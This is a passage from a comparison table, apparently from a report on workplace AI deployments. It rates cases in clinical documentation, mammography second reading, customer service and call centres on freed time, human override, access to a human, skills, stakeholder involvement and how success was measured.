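| Chores or expertise | Mostly chores, but some judgement where writing is part of thinking | Expertise: the second expert reading of most scans | The core work of customer service agents, especially simpler questions | Routine queries, which were part of call-centre workers' core work |
| Freed time planned and measured | Time saved measured; its later use mostly not measured | Fewer readings; use of the time not measured | Planned as a cost saving; employees were promised part of the gains | 8,500 people trained for design advice; how many moved and stayed not measured |
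| Someone can understand, change and stop it | Staff can edit or reject drafts, but some barely check them | Radiologists could overrule the score on every scan | Managers added human support when quality fell; agents' control not measured | Not measured |
| Person served can reach a human | Yes, the professional is present | A radiologist read every scan; access to one not measured | Promised since 2025; success rate not measured | Not measured |
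| Skills kept up | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | New skills taught; whether people kept them up not measured |
| Those affected had a say | Many clinicians could choose whether to use one; few councils involved clients | Women could decline to take part; influence on the design not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Success judged by outcomes for people | Staff well-being often measured; benefits to patients and clients rarely | Yes: cancers found, cancers missed and false alarms, but not deaths | Mostly cost and speed, with some figures on satisfaction | Queries handled and sales; outcomes for staff and customers not measured |
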